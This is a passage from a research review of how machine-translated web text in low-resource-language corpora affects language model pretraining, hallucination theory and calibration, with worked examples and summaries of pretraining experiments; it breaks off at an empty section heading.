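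Translation quality affected some detectors. When the language models had labelled examples, they flagged about 46% of low-quality translations and 16% of high-quality ones. For mDeBERTa with longer passages, the rate fell from 88% to 55% as quality rose, while for XLM-R it stayed between 80% and 83%. A filter that removes mainly poor translations could still be useful, since those are likely to contain more changed facts, but a fluent sentence with one wrong number could easily pass it.

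All of these results compare MT with human translation, but a developer filtering the web mostly needs to separate MT from native text. Native text might be easier to tell from MT because it has no translationese. But it also varies much more in subject and style than the test sets, and the trouble with medical text suggests that unfamiliar native writing could be flagged too. In *Automatic Discrimination of Human and Neural Machine Translation in Multilingual Scenarios*, Chichirau, van Noord and Toral (2023) noted that in many practical uses nobody knows whether a text is a translation. They planned a classifier that would separate original text, human translation and MT.

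Yemanberhan and colleagues could not rule out that some of the reference translations they treated as human began as MT that a person then corrected. Such text resembles MT more than unaided human translation does, so it would make the detectors look less accurate than they are.

### Removing, labelling or down-weighting

Even the better detectors would discard a lot of human-written text, which is a serious loss in a language that has little. On 300-token passages from the Swahili FLORES+ set, XLM-R flagged 76.8% of machine translations and wrongly flagged 26.8% of human ones. In a collection of 1,000 texts, 400 of them machine-translated, filtering at these rates would cut the machine-translated share from 40% to 17.4%, but it would remove 161 of the 600 human texts and shrink the whole collection by 47%. If the detection rate for machine translations fell by ten percentage points on output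 from unfamiliar systems, the remaining machine-translated share would be 23.2%.

Removal is much more attractive in Afrikaans. At mDeBERTa's FLORES+ rates, removing the texts it flags would cut the MT share from 40% to 1.5% and lose only 4% of the human texts. Given the contrast between the two languages, a developer can't assume that a detector that works in one smaller language will work in another.

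The same error rate matters more in a language with less text. FineWeb2 contains about 570 million words of Swahili and 589 billion words of Russian. A developer could lose a quarter of the human-written Russian and still have hundreds of times as many words as the entire Swahili collection. If 40% of the Swahili words were MT, a filter with XLM-R's error rate would delete about 92 million words of human writing. The deleted machine translations might also have contained true information available nowhere else in Swahili. Whether the cleaner text is worth this loss depends on how much harm the MT does.

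Rules based on plug-in traces should delete much less human writing, since a page normally has these traces only if a plug-in has processed it. They also take little compute, even on billions of pages. Their main drawback is that a developer has to start from the raw HTML, and many ready-made corpora contain only the extracted text. These rules are a sensible first step, but they miss translations that carry no traces.

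Counting the languages in which a sentence appears could find some of the remaining machine-translated text. This requires comparing each language with many others, which takes a lot of computation, and it works only if the matching software handles the smaller language well. A simple cut-off would also delete scripture and other human translations. LASER tends to score machine translation above human translation, which might reduce that problem slightly, but not enough to make the count safe as the only test.

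If developers label documents instead of deleting them, they don't have to decide what to remove before anyone knows what harm it does. HPLT's developers use a classifier to label documents by register, or type of text, and version 3.0 has these labels for 104 languages. A label for suspected MT could work the same way. For version 4.0, the developers plan to release the full collection as it was before deduplication and filtering, with scores from several quality classifiers. Users could then apply their own filtering rules, although an MT label based on wording may be wrong as often as the detectors described above.

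Developers can also keep suspected translations but train on them less often. FineWeb2 already repeats some documents up to ten times depending on how many copies existed, and a developer could similarly weight texts by how likely they are to be MT. Suppose the developer in the Swahili example gives every text that XLM-R flags half the weight of the others. The effective MT share falls from 40% to 32%, about a third of the improvement from deleting the flagged texts, but all 600 human texts stay in the collection.

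## What statistical theory predicts

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting its corpus, whether or not the corpus is true. If a mistranslation occurs often enough, a model lowers its training loss by learning it. Statistical theory can partly predict which translation errors will do the most harm.

### Calibrated to the corpus, wrong about the world

Suppose a corpus gives the opening date of a clinic 100 times. Sixty mentions have the right date, 3 April. The other forty come from a translation system that misread the American date 4/3 as 4 March. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. If the model gives 4 March a probability of q and 3 April the rest, its average loss on the date is

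$$L(q)=-0.6\ln(1-q)-0.4\ln q$$

The loss reaches its minimum, 0.67, at q = 0.4. A model that gave the true date a probability of 99% would have a loss of 1.85, so training lowers that probability towards 60%, the true date's share in the corpus.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a more general form of this argument to explain why pretrained models tend to be calibrated. Horokh and Rizzo (2026) give a short proof in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, notes on a lecture by Kalai. They multiply the model's probability for some group of statements by 1 + α and rescale so that all probabilities sum to 1. At α = 0, the slope of the loss equals the model's probability for the group minus the group's share of the corpus. If the model gave 4 March a probability of 30% and its share of the corpus was 40%, the slope would be 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so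 raising that probability would lower the loss. If the model is flexible enough to make such adjustments, training can stop lowering the loss only when the two figures match.

This kind of calibration compares the model with its corpus, whereas expected calibration error (ECE) compares it with the truth. For example, a corpus might have the same 60–40 split for many dates, and a model might always give the more common version with 60% confidence. Its ECE is 0.40 if that version is always right (100% accuracy) and 0.60 if it is always the mistranslation (0% accuracy), even though the model matches its corpus perfectly in both cases. Its confidence would match the truth only if the more common version were right for 60% of the dates.

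### Random and systematic errors

Now suppose the forty bad mentions come from many different systems, and each has a different wrong date. The model still gives the right date a probability of 60%, but each wrong date gets only 1%.

The difference matters for methods that catch errors by checking whether a model's answers are consistent. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple one in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in which a model answers a question twice and declines to answer if the two responses are inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four leading models they tested, but it also removed some correct answers. The table shows how the method would work on the clinic's date if the model reproduced the corpus frequencies exactly and the two answers were independent.

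| | Same error 40 times | 40 different errors |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers that are wrong | 40% | 40% |
| Cases in which two answers agree | 52% | 36.4% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 31% | 1% |

Systematic errors can also change the model's most likely answer. Suppose the correct date is 3 April and 60 of the 100 mentions are wrong. If all 60 said 4 March, the model's most likely answer would be 4 March. If all 60 gave different dates, it would still be 3 April, at 40% against 1% for each wrong date.

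Machine translation probably produces both consistent and varied errors. A system that misreads one American date will tend to misread others in the same way, and a popular plug-in can repeat its errors across thousands of sites. Different systems, or different versions of one system, are more likely to make different mistakes. None of the corpus audits measured the proportion of each kind.

### Kalai and Vempala's lower bound

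A model trained on a corpus with no errors can still state falsehoods. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

The predictions assume an idealised corpus. Each document is drawn independently from an unchanging source, contains at most one fact and has no errors. The facts are arbitrary, like what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, so a model cannot infer the ones it has not seen. There are far more plausible falsehoods than facts, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The model generates text without a prompt.

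Under these conditions, the following holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

$$g(H)\ \ge\ \widehat{MF}-\text{Mis}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here g(H) is the share of the model's statements that are false, and MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents, n. Mis measures how far the model is from matching the frequencies in the source, on a scale from 0 to 1. Falsehoods outnumber facts by at least a factor of e^s, so the third term is small when s is large.

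New documents from the source will contain facts that the training data lacked, so a calibrated model must give unseen statements about as much total probability as they will actually have. The model can't distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. A model that only repeated its training data would avoid this, but it would be miscalibrated because it would give new statements no probability.

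The bound can't be much higher in general, because Kalai and Vempala describe a calibrated model, useless in practice, whose hallucination rate is no higher than the share of training facts that appear only once.

### Estimating what a corpus leaves out

The share of facts seen once comes from the Good-Turing estimate, a method for judging how much a sample has missed. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 mentions of facts, and 2,000 of the facts appear only once. If one removes a mention at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else is 2,000 in 10,000. It is therefore reasonable to expect that about 20% of new mentions from the same source will be of unseen facts:

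$$\widehat{MF}=\frac{2{,}000}{10{,}000}=0.20$$

A perfectly calibrated model should then hallucinate on about 20% of its statements of this kind. With such a small sample, the bound guarantees a rate of only about 14% at 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), because its last term is 0.06. With 10 million mentions, that term is only 0.002.

The third term can matter more. Each birthday has 364 wrong answers and one right one, so at 99% confidence the term is about 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is too weak to be useful. Kalai and colleagues later proved a version that covers prompts and "I don't know" answers, in which the corresponding term is only 2/364. Its sampling term is larger, at about 0.04 for 10 million training examples, so this version also needs a lot of data.

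The bound also applies separately to each type of fact, which matters when a language's corpus is mostly translated. Suppose a Swahili corpus has 90,000 mentions of facts from translated English pages and 10,000 mentions of local facts. If 4,500 of the translated mentions and 2,000 of the local ones are the only mention of their fact, the single-mention rate is 6.5% overall but 20% for local facts. Adding more translated English would lower the overall rate without teaching the model any more local facts.

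### Copies and translations are not independent

If a second website reprints each of the 2,000 facts that appeared once, the corpus grows to 12,000 mentions and no fact appears only once, so the Good-Turing estimate falls from 20% to zero. But the reprints add no new facts, so about 20% of new, independent mentions would still be of facts the corpus lacks. The estimate fails because it assumes that mentions are drawn independently, and the reprints are copied from earlier mentions.

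Translating the 2,000 facts would have the same effect. Kalai and Vempala count facts by meaning, so a Swahili translation of an English sentence is a second mention of the same fact. Deduplication would remove exact reprints and restore the estimate, but it would leave translations and reworded copies in place. Counting the facts that appear once in a deduplicated web corpus could therefore still overstate the corpus's coverage.

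Copies can still change how a model behaves. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the bound with simple word-pair models trained on 10,000 film records. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to 50%. This is consistent with the bound because miscalibration rose too.

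They then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies. In one setting, about 28% of the facts appeared once. Repeating 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage cut the hallucination rate of Google's T5-small by about 40%, with little change in accuracy on direct questions. The repetition made the model overconfident about the repeated facts, so it generated uncertain ones less often. In two GPT-2 models, however, repetition at the end increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8 to 10%.

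Miao and Kearns argue that these results challenge the practice of removing duplicates everywhere. They also warn that a model may bring up repeated facts too often, and that the results may not extend beyond structured biographies. Their data also differs from web text in that every example they repeated was true. The same overconfidence would presumably be harmful if the repeated text were a mistranslation.

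### Errors in the data and rewards for guessing

The theory is least developed on how errors in training data affect a model, which is the question that matters most for machine translation. Kalai and colleagues note that large corpora contain many factual errors, which "may be replicated by base models" (models that have had only pretraining). They consider this too obvious to need formal treatment, and expect real error rates to be higher than their bounds for clean data. Horokh and Rizzo describe hallucinations that come from mistakes in the training data as more predictable and so less interesting. The theorems assume clean data to show that bad data isn't the only cause of hallucinations, so they provide no estimate of how much harm a given number of mistranslations would do.

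According to Kalai and colleagues, the training that follows pretraining can reduce some errors learned from the corpus, such as common misconceptions. But developers choose models partly by their scores on popular tests, and nine of the ten tests they examined mark each answer as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while admitting ignorance scores zero.

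*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes telling the model in advance that a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so that it should answer only when its confidence exceeds t. If t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Suppose a corpus gives a clinic's date 100 times, 60 of them wrongly as 4 March, and the model is 60% confident in that date. By its own estimate, answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so it should decline. If 90 mentions carried the error and the model were 90% confident, the estimate would be 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, and it would give the wrong date. The penalty discourages guessing, but it doesn't prevent errors when the corpus has made the model confident in a falsehood.

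### Objections to the theory

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question what Kalai and Vempala's framework counts as true, since it treats any statement that the source can produce as a "fact". If the source is the Swahili web, including its mistranslations, a language model that repeats one is not hallucinating by this definition. Kalai and Vempala had anticipated this objection, writing that one could define the facts separately without changing the results. The lower bound would then remain valid, but it would still not measure the added harm from errors in the corpus.

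Das and Srivastava also show that a model will very probably hallucinate if it gives substantial probability to statements outside its training data, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone won't prevent this. They still assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, reject that assumption for science, where known patterns make some new claims more plausible than others. If a model's plausible new claims each have a 50% chance of being true, it will make one discovery for every hallucination on average. In experiments on materials and DNA sequences, training sets with more facts seen once led to more correct discoveries, so rare facts are not simply a defect in a corpus. The assumption remains more reasonable for names, dates and doses,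 which translation errors often damage.

Researchers also dispute whether hallucination is inevitable. Earlier work used the theory of computation to show that any model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) reply that those inputs may be too rare to matter much, and prove that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. Smaller languages have too little such data. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, since a system could answer from a fixed database and otherwise say "I don't know".

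Even a well-calibrated model can withhold correct answers when it declines to answer questions it is unsure about. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. Calibration ensures that confidence is right on average, but to avoid errors without losing many correct answers, a model also needs to give its correct answers clearly higher confidence than its wrong ones.

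### Predictions for translated text

The theorists wrote about training data in general, so most predictions about machine translation are inferences from their work. The table separates these inferences from the researchers' own predictions and findings.

| What the corpus contains | Prediction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors of any kind | The model repeats some of them and makes more errors than it would with clean data | Kalai and colleagues |
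| Scattered translation errors | Confidence falls, but the most likely answer usually stays right | Inference |
| The same translation error many times | The model favours the falsehood once it outnumbers the truth, and grows more confident with each repetition | Inference |
| Many arbitrary facts seen only once | A calibrated model hallucinates at about that rate or higher | Kalai and Vempala |
| Repeated true statements | Hallucination can fall without any new knowledge | Miao and Kearns, in small models |
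| Copies of a mistranslation | The same harm as a systematic error, even if only one system made the mistake once | Inference |
| Little native text | The model hallucinates more about local subjects, even if translated text improves its average | Inference |

Some of these effects would make a model more truthful and others less, so the theory does not predict whether adding machine-translated text makes a model less truthful overall. Translation can supply true facts that were missing from the web in a small language, and the net effect depends on error rates that nobody has measured for web text.

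The predictions imply different test results. Scattered errors should mostly reduce a model's confidence in correct answers, so a test that scores only the top answer could miss this effect. Systematic errors should make the model confidently give the same wrong answer each time. A shortage of native text should make the model less accurate on local subjects than on subjects that English pages cover well, but a test translated from English would contain few questions about local subjects.

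## Experiments that pretrain models on translated text

The most direct way to test these predictions is to pretrain one model on translated text and another on native text and compare them. Several teams have done this since 2024, but they used translations they had commissioned rather than scraped. On standard tests, their models usually score close to models trained on native text and sometimes higher. They do worse on idioms and local knowledge, which English pages rarely cover. None of the teams measured calibration. *TransBERT* (2026) notes that research on training language models with translations is still limited, especially in low-resource settings.

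### Equal amounts of native and translated text

Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data*, came closest to isolating the effect of translation. They collected web pages in English, Hindi and Gujarati by the same method, and translated pages between English and the two Indian languages with IndicTrans2, an open machine translation system. They then pretrained small models on equal amounts of either native or translated text. The Hindi and English models had 85 million parameters, and the Gujarati models had 28 million.

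The researchers first filtered some of the translated text, using a very small model pretrained on native web text to measure each document's perplexity and removing noisy documents based on these scores. Some models also received extra native text, equal to 10% of their earlier training data. The table shows average scores on tasks such as classifying reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

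| Pretraining text | Hindi | Gujarati | English (translated from Hindi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 77.6 | 80.0 | 76.9 |
| Translated, unfiltered | 74.3 | 77.7 | 71.8 |
| Translated, filtered | 76.6 | 79.6 | 74.6 |
| Translated, filtered, plus 10% native | 77.5 | 80.2 | 75.8 |

Training on translated text lowered the scores by 2 to 5 points. Filtering and adding a little native text recovered essentially all of the loss in Hindi and Gujarati and most of it in English. Grammar was harder to recover. On a test of judging whether English sentences are acceptable, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the model trained on native text scored 40.3 and the best model trained on translations scored 35.8. Part of the loss may not come from translation, because Hindi and English web pages cover different subjects.

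Idahl and colleagues also compared equal amounts of text, and in their case translations gave better results. They pretrained 2.15-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of either native web text from HPLT 2.0 or their own translations. By the end of training, the models trained on translations scored about 15% higher on average across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. They reached the native models' final score after 28 billion tokens.

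The two results probably differ because of the source pages. Idahl and colleagues compared translations of highly rated English pages with less strictly selected native text, and they accept that better source pages could explain the whole gain. The Hindi and Gujarati results support this explanation, since translation lowered scores when the researchers collected the source and native pages in the same way.

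The choice of tests may also have favored the translated corpus, since many multilingual tests are translated from English. Idahl and colleagues looked for the documents most similar to each test question, and for most tests they found more of them in the translated corpus than in the native one.

### More translated text than the language has native text

Developers who work on lower-resource languages rarely have equal amounts of native and translated text to choose between, and they want translation to supply text that doesn't exist. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on English text and its translations into nine languages, with no native text in those nine.

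The researchers started with 100 billion tokens of English web pages selected for educational value. They split the pages into sentences, translated each sentence separately with a version of NLLB-200 (an open machine translation system covering 200 languages), and reassembled the documents. They chose a small version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to see how low translation quality could go. Translating everything into one language took at most a week on a single GPU. They pretrained a model, also with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 1.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 150 billion for each of the ten languages.

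The table compares the model's average accuracy with that of Gemma, a 2.6-billion-parameter model from Google, and that of the best other model tested in each language.

| Language | Trained on translations | Gemma | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 44.44 | 40.18 | 40.60 |
| Welsh | 38.69 | 32.28 | 37.07 |
| Arabic | 39.30 | 37.26 | 39.97 |
| Indonesian | 47.54 | 48.27 | 49.44 |
| French | 46.11 | 49.78 | 48.69 |
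| English (original text) | 56.30 | 62.39 | 62.93 |

The model led in Swahili and Welsh, the two languages with the least native text, and trailed clearly in French and English. This is good evidence that 150 billion tokens of translated Swahili are more useful than the small amount of Swahili in an ordinary multilingual corpus. It is only weak evidence on whether translated text is as good as native text, because the other models differ in size, design and training data, and Wang and colleagues did not train a model on native text for comparison.

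Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, made a more controlled comparison in Indonesian and Tamil. They pretrained models with 124, 355 and 774 million parameters on either native text (4.3 billion tokens for Indonesian, 5 billion for Tamil) or text translated from English (2.9 billion and 4.8 billion tokens). They then continued pretraining some of the models trained on translated text, using 1 billion tokens of native Indonesian or 2.5 billion of native Tamil.

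The researchers then fine-tuned every model on translated examples of each task and tested it on separate benchmark questions in the language. The table shows the results for the largest models. Accuracy is balanced, so each type of answer counts equally. In the inference test, the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Pretraining text | Indonesian sentiment | Indonesian inference | Indonesian toxicity | Tamil sentiment | Tamil inference |
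|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 37.1 | 41.0 | 75.8 | 40.0 |
| Native | 63.7 | 56.6 | 54.7 | 86.2 | 43.4 |
| Translated | 62.6 | 61.6 | 45.2 | 90.6 | 43.6 |
| Translated, then native | 63.7 | 61.4 | 48.3 | 92.1 | 45.6 |

Models pretrained on translations did at least as well on sentiment and inference as models pretrained on native text, except in Indonesian sentiment, where they scored about a point lower. Fine-tuning may explain some of this result, since examples written in translationese would suit a model that had already learned from it. The Tamil inference test is also weak evidence, because even a model with no pretraining scored within six points of the best one.

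Pretraining on translations first helped when native text was scarce. In Tamil, models pretrained on translations, with continued pretraining on 2.5 billion native tokens, predicted native text better than models trained on 5 billion native tokens alone. The models that used translations also trained on more text in total, so the result shows that translations are a useful addition to native text, but not that they are equivalent to it.

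### Idioms and local knowledge

Toxicity detection was the clear exception in Indonesian. Across the three model sizes, models pretrained only on translations scored 8 to 10 points below those pretrained on native text, and continued pretraining on native text narrowed the gap to 3 to 6 points. Velasco and Roque attribute the gap to culture, since what counts as an insult depends on local slang and references that are rare in translated English pages.

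The model trained by Wang and colleagues had a similar weakness. On COPAL-ID, a set of cause-and-effect questions that Indonesians wrote about local life, it scored 48.84%, which is no better than guessing between the two options. It scored 60.6% on the Indonesian version of XCOPA, a similar test adapted from English. Other models also scored lower on COPAL-ID than on XCOPA, but by only 4 to 10 points, compared with almost 12 for this one.

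Adding a modest amount of ordinary web text closed much of the gap. The researchers continued pretraining for 90 billion tokens, half from the translated corpus and half from ordinary web pages. The web pages covered ten languages, with about 4.5 billion tokens per language. The COPAL-ID score rose to 57.61%, above every general multilingual model in the comparison but below two models built for Southeast Asian languages.

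The average score on French tests of grammar and vocabulary also rose, from 65.13%, the lowest of any model tested, to 74.79%. Each test apparently has only 119 questions, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Wang and colleagues did not train a version that continued on translations alone, but after 1.5 trillion tokens, another 45 billion of the same kind are unlikely to have caused such large improvements.

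Idahl and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared equal amounts of native and translated text. They pretrained four Norwegian models, two on native text and two on translations by different MT systems. In one test the models completed Norwegian idioms, and in another they answered multiple-choice questions from quizzes by the national broadcaster, NRK. The models trained on native text scored higher on both tests throughout training, and also on average across a wider set of Norwegian tasks.

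The NRK quiz is the closest these experiments come to a controlled test of factual recall. Models trained on native text scored higher on it, even though the translations came from better pages. But the quiz mixes questions about Norway with questions about the wider world, so the models trained on translations may have known less only about Norway. At later stages of training, they did better than the models trained on native text on Norwegian versions of two English tests, one of common sense and one of elementary science. Models therefore seem to learn partly different facts from native and translated text, as one would expect, since the pages cover different subjects.

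### Exam questions and common misconceptions

Wang and colleagues' broadest knowledge test was Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU with four options per question. Their model averaged 25.67% across nine languages, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Translation can't be the main reason for the low score, because the model scored only 24.66% in English, which it learned from the original pages.

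The score also underestimates what the model had learned. After training it on the web text, the researchers trained it on another 60 billion tokens, which included multiple-choice questions generated from English pages, other questions and answers, and computer code. Its Global-MMLU average rose from 26.48% to 32.31%, and its Swahili score of 31.11% was the highest of any model tested. The generated questions were in English, so the model must have either applied facts it already knew to a new format or carried facts over from English to Swahili.

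Wang and colleagues test truthfulness separately, reporting scores in three languages on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They include Pythia and TinyLlama, two models trained mainly on English, in the table to show what a model can score with little knowledge of Swahili or Welsh.

| Model | English | Swahili | Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|
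| Trained on translations | 22.89% | 33.95% | 27.07% |
| After adding web text | 21.66% | 28.38% | 26.40% |
| After adding questions, answers and code | 25.58% | 22.06% | 26.80% |
| Pythia | 22.77% | 24.54% | 27.60% |
| TinyLlama | 22.28% | 24.78% | 28.00% |

The paper gives no chance level, and the number of options varies between questions. Guessing should score between 20% and 25% in English, so the English result is at chance. The Welsh result is no better than those of the two English models. Only the first Swahili score is clearly higher, by about nine points, more than random variation would explain on a test of roughly 800 questions.

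Even that score is weak evidence of truthfulness. AfriTeVa, a model for African languages, had the highest Swahili TruthfulQA score in the study, 35.32%, but scored close to chance on most of the other Swahili tests. A model can apparently do well on this version of TruthfulQA with little factual knowledge, perhaps because it is biased toward the wording of certain answers.

Between the first and last versions, the TruthfulQA score fell by 12 points while Swahili accuracy on science questions rose from 27.70% to 33.81%. Web text may have taught the model popular misconceptions that the educational pages lacked, but the drop continued in the final stage, when most of the new material was of a different kind. The overall Swahili average doesn't show the drop, since it hardly moved after the web text was added. Without TruthfulQA, the model would still lead Gemma in Swahili by about three points.

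### Does better translation make a better model?

If poor translation harms models, models trained on better translations should do better. The Tamil results above are surprising because the Tamil translator was very weak. Its score on BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality, was 4.6, compared with 38.7 for the Indonesian translator.

BLEU compares a translation with a human reference by counting shared sequences of words:

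$$\text{BLEU}=100\times\text{BP}\times(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the translation that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the shares for sequences of two, three and four words. The penalty BP lowers the score of translations shorter than the reference and equals 1 for all others. If BP is 1 and 32% of the words, 8% of the pairs, 2.5% of the triples and 0.7% of the four-word sequences match, the score is 4.6.

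Tamil text with a BLEU score of 4.6 can still make sense. Tamil attaches much of its grammar to the ends of words, so a single wrong suffix makes a nearly correct word count as a mismatch. This makes BLEU scores hard to compare across languages. Many of the Tamil sentences must still have been poor, but they were good enough to teach a model to recognise positive reviews, a task that doesn't require the names and dates in a review to be right.

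Other researchers have compared MT systems within the same language. Wang and colleagues translated English pages into French, German and Spanish with Mistral-7B, a general language model that could translate passages longer than a sentence. A model trained on these translations averaged 46.65% across the three languages and English, and one trained on the NLLB-200 translations averaged 47.16%. Idahl and colleagues compared three systems in Swedish and also found almost no difference between the resulting models on standard tests, although people had rated one system's output far above another's.

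Idahl and colleagues found differences in the models' own writing. They had a language model judge the fluency of sentence continuations in five languages, and models trained on better translations won more often. The judge also rated the models trained on translations at least as fluent as one trained on native text. People who compared continuations in six languages, however, preferred the native model in five of them. They gave only 482 judgments, about half of them for Swedish. The language model's ratings may also be biased, since Zhang and colleagues found that language models used as judges favour machine-translated text.

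Kunz (2026), in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, studied how translation quality affects a model's ability to predict native text. She pretrained English models with 125 million parameters on web pages that Google's Gemma 3 had translated from 24 languages. With up to a gigabyte of training text per model, a model trained on native English reached a perplexity of 15.3 on native English web pages. The best model trained on translations, which were from Swedish, reached 21.0. The native model had an advantage because its training and test text came from the same corpus. Among the models trained on translations, those whose source languages Gemma translates well performed much better, with correlations between translation quality and perplexity of −0.80 to −0.86.

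Translation quality did not predict how well Kunz's models distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Among models trained on the larger amount of text, those whose source language had syntax more like English did better on that test. The corpora also differed in subject matter, so these correlations don't isolate the effect of translation errors. Translating into most smaller languages is harder than translating into English, so the damage there could be greater.

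Doshi and colleagues found the largest effect on ordinary tests. Among their smallest models, one trained on filtered English translations from Hindi averaged 68.6, one trained on filtered translations from Gujarati averaged 60.5, and one trained on native English text averaged 70.9. About half of the gap between the Gujarati-based model and the native one comes from a single test of sentence similarity. The researchers suspect that the Gujarati translations were worse, or that Hindi web pages produce better English because they already contain many English words.

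Translation quality thus seems to affect how well a model predicts and writes a language, but the difference mostly does not show up in multiple-choice test scores. None of these experiments varied only the number of factual errors, so even a clear benefit from better translation would not show whether errors such as wrong dates and missing negations had made a model less truthful.

### Why these results don't settle the question for scraped translations

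Translations scraped from the web often come from weaker source pages and older systems than the translations made for these experiments. The good results in Swahili therefore apply to translated educational pages and can't be extended to scraped translations of low-quality articles.

The "native" text in these comparisons may also contain scraped MT. Doshi and colleagues added parts of OSCAR and mC4 to their own collected pages, and Wang and colleagues took much of their web text from mC4 and CC100. Neither team describes removing machine-translated pages. If some of the native text was scraped MT, the comparison would underestimate any advantage of truly native writing. HPLT 2.0 is a cleaner baseline because its developers removed pages with traces of translation plug-ins.

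All the models are small, with 28 million to 2.15 billion parameters. Larger models can remember more facts that occur only once or twice in their training data, and could remember more of the mistranslated ones too. They might also be better at recognising claims that conflict with the rest of the corpus. Kunz points out that larger models could be more robust to translationese or more affected by it, and the existing experiments can't show which.

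Accuracy scores also do not measure calibration. Training on a corpus with systematic translation errors could make a model more accurate overall but also more overconfident, and the accuracy tables in this section would show only the gain in accuracy.

Commissioned translation is growing faster than the research on its effects. The translated corpus by Idahl and colleagues, which shares several contributors with *HPLT 3.0*, is 182 times the size of HPLT's native collection in Maltese and 153 times in Irish. The corpus's benefits are unproven in the languages that gain the most text, because the main comparison covered five languages with far more native text.

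Idahl and colleagues recommend using the translations alongside native text, not in place of it, and call for further studies of translation systems, larger models and tests written in each language. They also want researchers to separate the effect of translation from that of the source pages. To help, they released several systems' translations of the same documents. They labelled the corpus as synthetic, but warn that web crawls may pick it up and feed it into future MT systems. Copies could easily lose the label, and developers would then be unable to tell them from other scraped text.

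### The missing experiment

No published experiment in this group compares equal amounts of native text, good MT commissioned for the experiment, and scraped MT, and then measures factual accuracy and calibration. The two kinds of MT differ in both source pages and translation quality, so a useful design would need four collections of text to separate these effects.

| Collection | Source pages | Translation |
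|---|---|---|
| Native | Pages written in the language | None |
| Good MT of good pages | English pages selected for quality | A strong recent system |
| Good MT of scraped pages | English originals of the scraped translations | The same recent system |
| Scraped MT | The same English originals | Whatever the publishers used |

The last two collections have the same content, so a difference between them would be due to translation quality. A difference between the two collections of good machine translations would be due to the source pages. The native pages should pass a quality filter as strict as the one for the good English pages. Otherwise, the experiment would repeat the main weakness of Idahl and colleagues' comparison.

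Researchers could build the scraped collection from pages that HPLT's pipeline now discards because their HTML has traces of a translation plug-in. Many of these pages link to their English originals. Indonesian would be a practical first language, since FineWeb2 has about 60 billion words of it, roughly a hundred times more than it has of Swahili. Researchers could then run a smaller version in Swahili to check whether the results hold where native text is scarce.

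Developers of models for small languages also have to decide whether to delete the MT they have already scraped. To inform that decision, researchers could keep the amount of native text fixed and train one model on that text repeatedly and another on the same text plus scraped MT. The second model might be less accurate on some facts but learn many others, and the balance could change with the share of MT.

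The test questions should come from native speakers and cover three kinds of facts: those stated in all four collections, local facts, and facts that the scraped translations got wrong. Software could find candidates for the last kind by comparing numbers, names and negations in the translations with the English originals, and bilingual readers could confirm them. In the earlier clinic example, the test would check whether the model repeats the wrong date, 4 March. Errors of this kind could be traced to MT, unlike a lower average score.

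Each question should also appear once with a passage that contains the answer. A model that still fails has trouble with the language, not just a gap in its knowledge. To measure calibration, the researchers would record the probability each model gives to every option and group the answers the same way for all models. The questions would have to be easy enough, or the models large enough, for accuracy to be well above chance.

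If two models each answer about 40% of questions correctly, the measured difference between them has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points on 800 questions and about 2 points on 5,000. Researchers should also train each model several times with different random starting points, but Idahl and colleagues trained each of theirs once.

Compute is not the main obstacle to this experiment. According to *HPLT 3.0*, pretraining a model with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 3,000 GPU-hours, so training on each of the four collections three times would take about 36,000. That is roughly 1% of the 3.1 million GPU-hours that Idahl and colleagues used, on a different type of chip, for the part of their corpus that language models translated. The experiment would also require writing and checking several thousand questions.

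## Experiments that add false, junk or repeated text

Several researchers have deliberately added false, junk or repeated text to training data, which lets them control how much of it the model sees. Nearly all of this work is in English, and none of it uses machine-translated web pages, so the results apply to those pages only by analogy. But some of the experiments test the theory's main prediction, that the same error repeated many times does more harm than an equal number of scattered errors.

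### Contradictory answers

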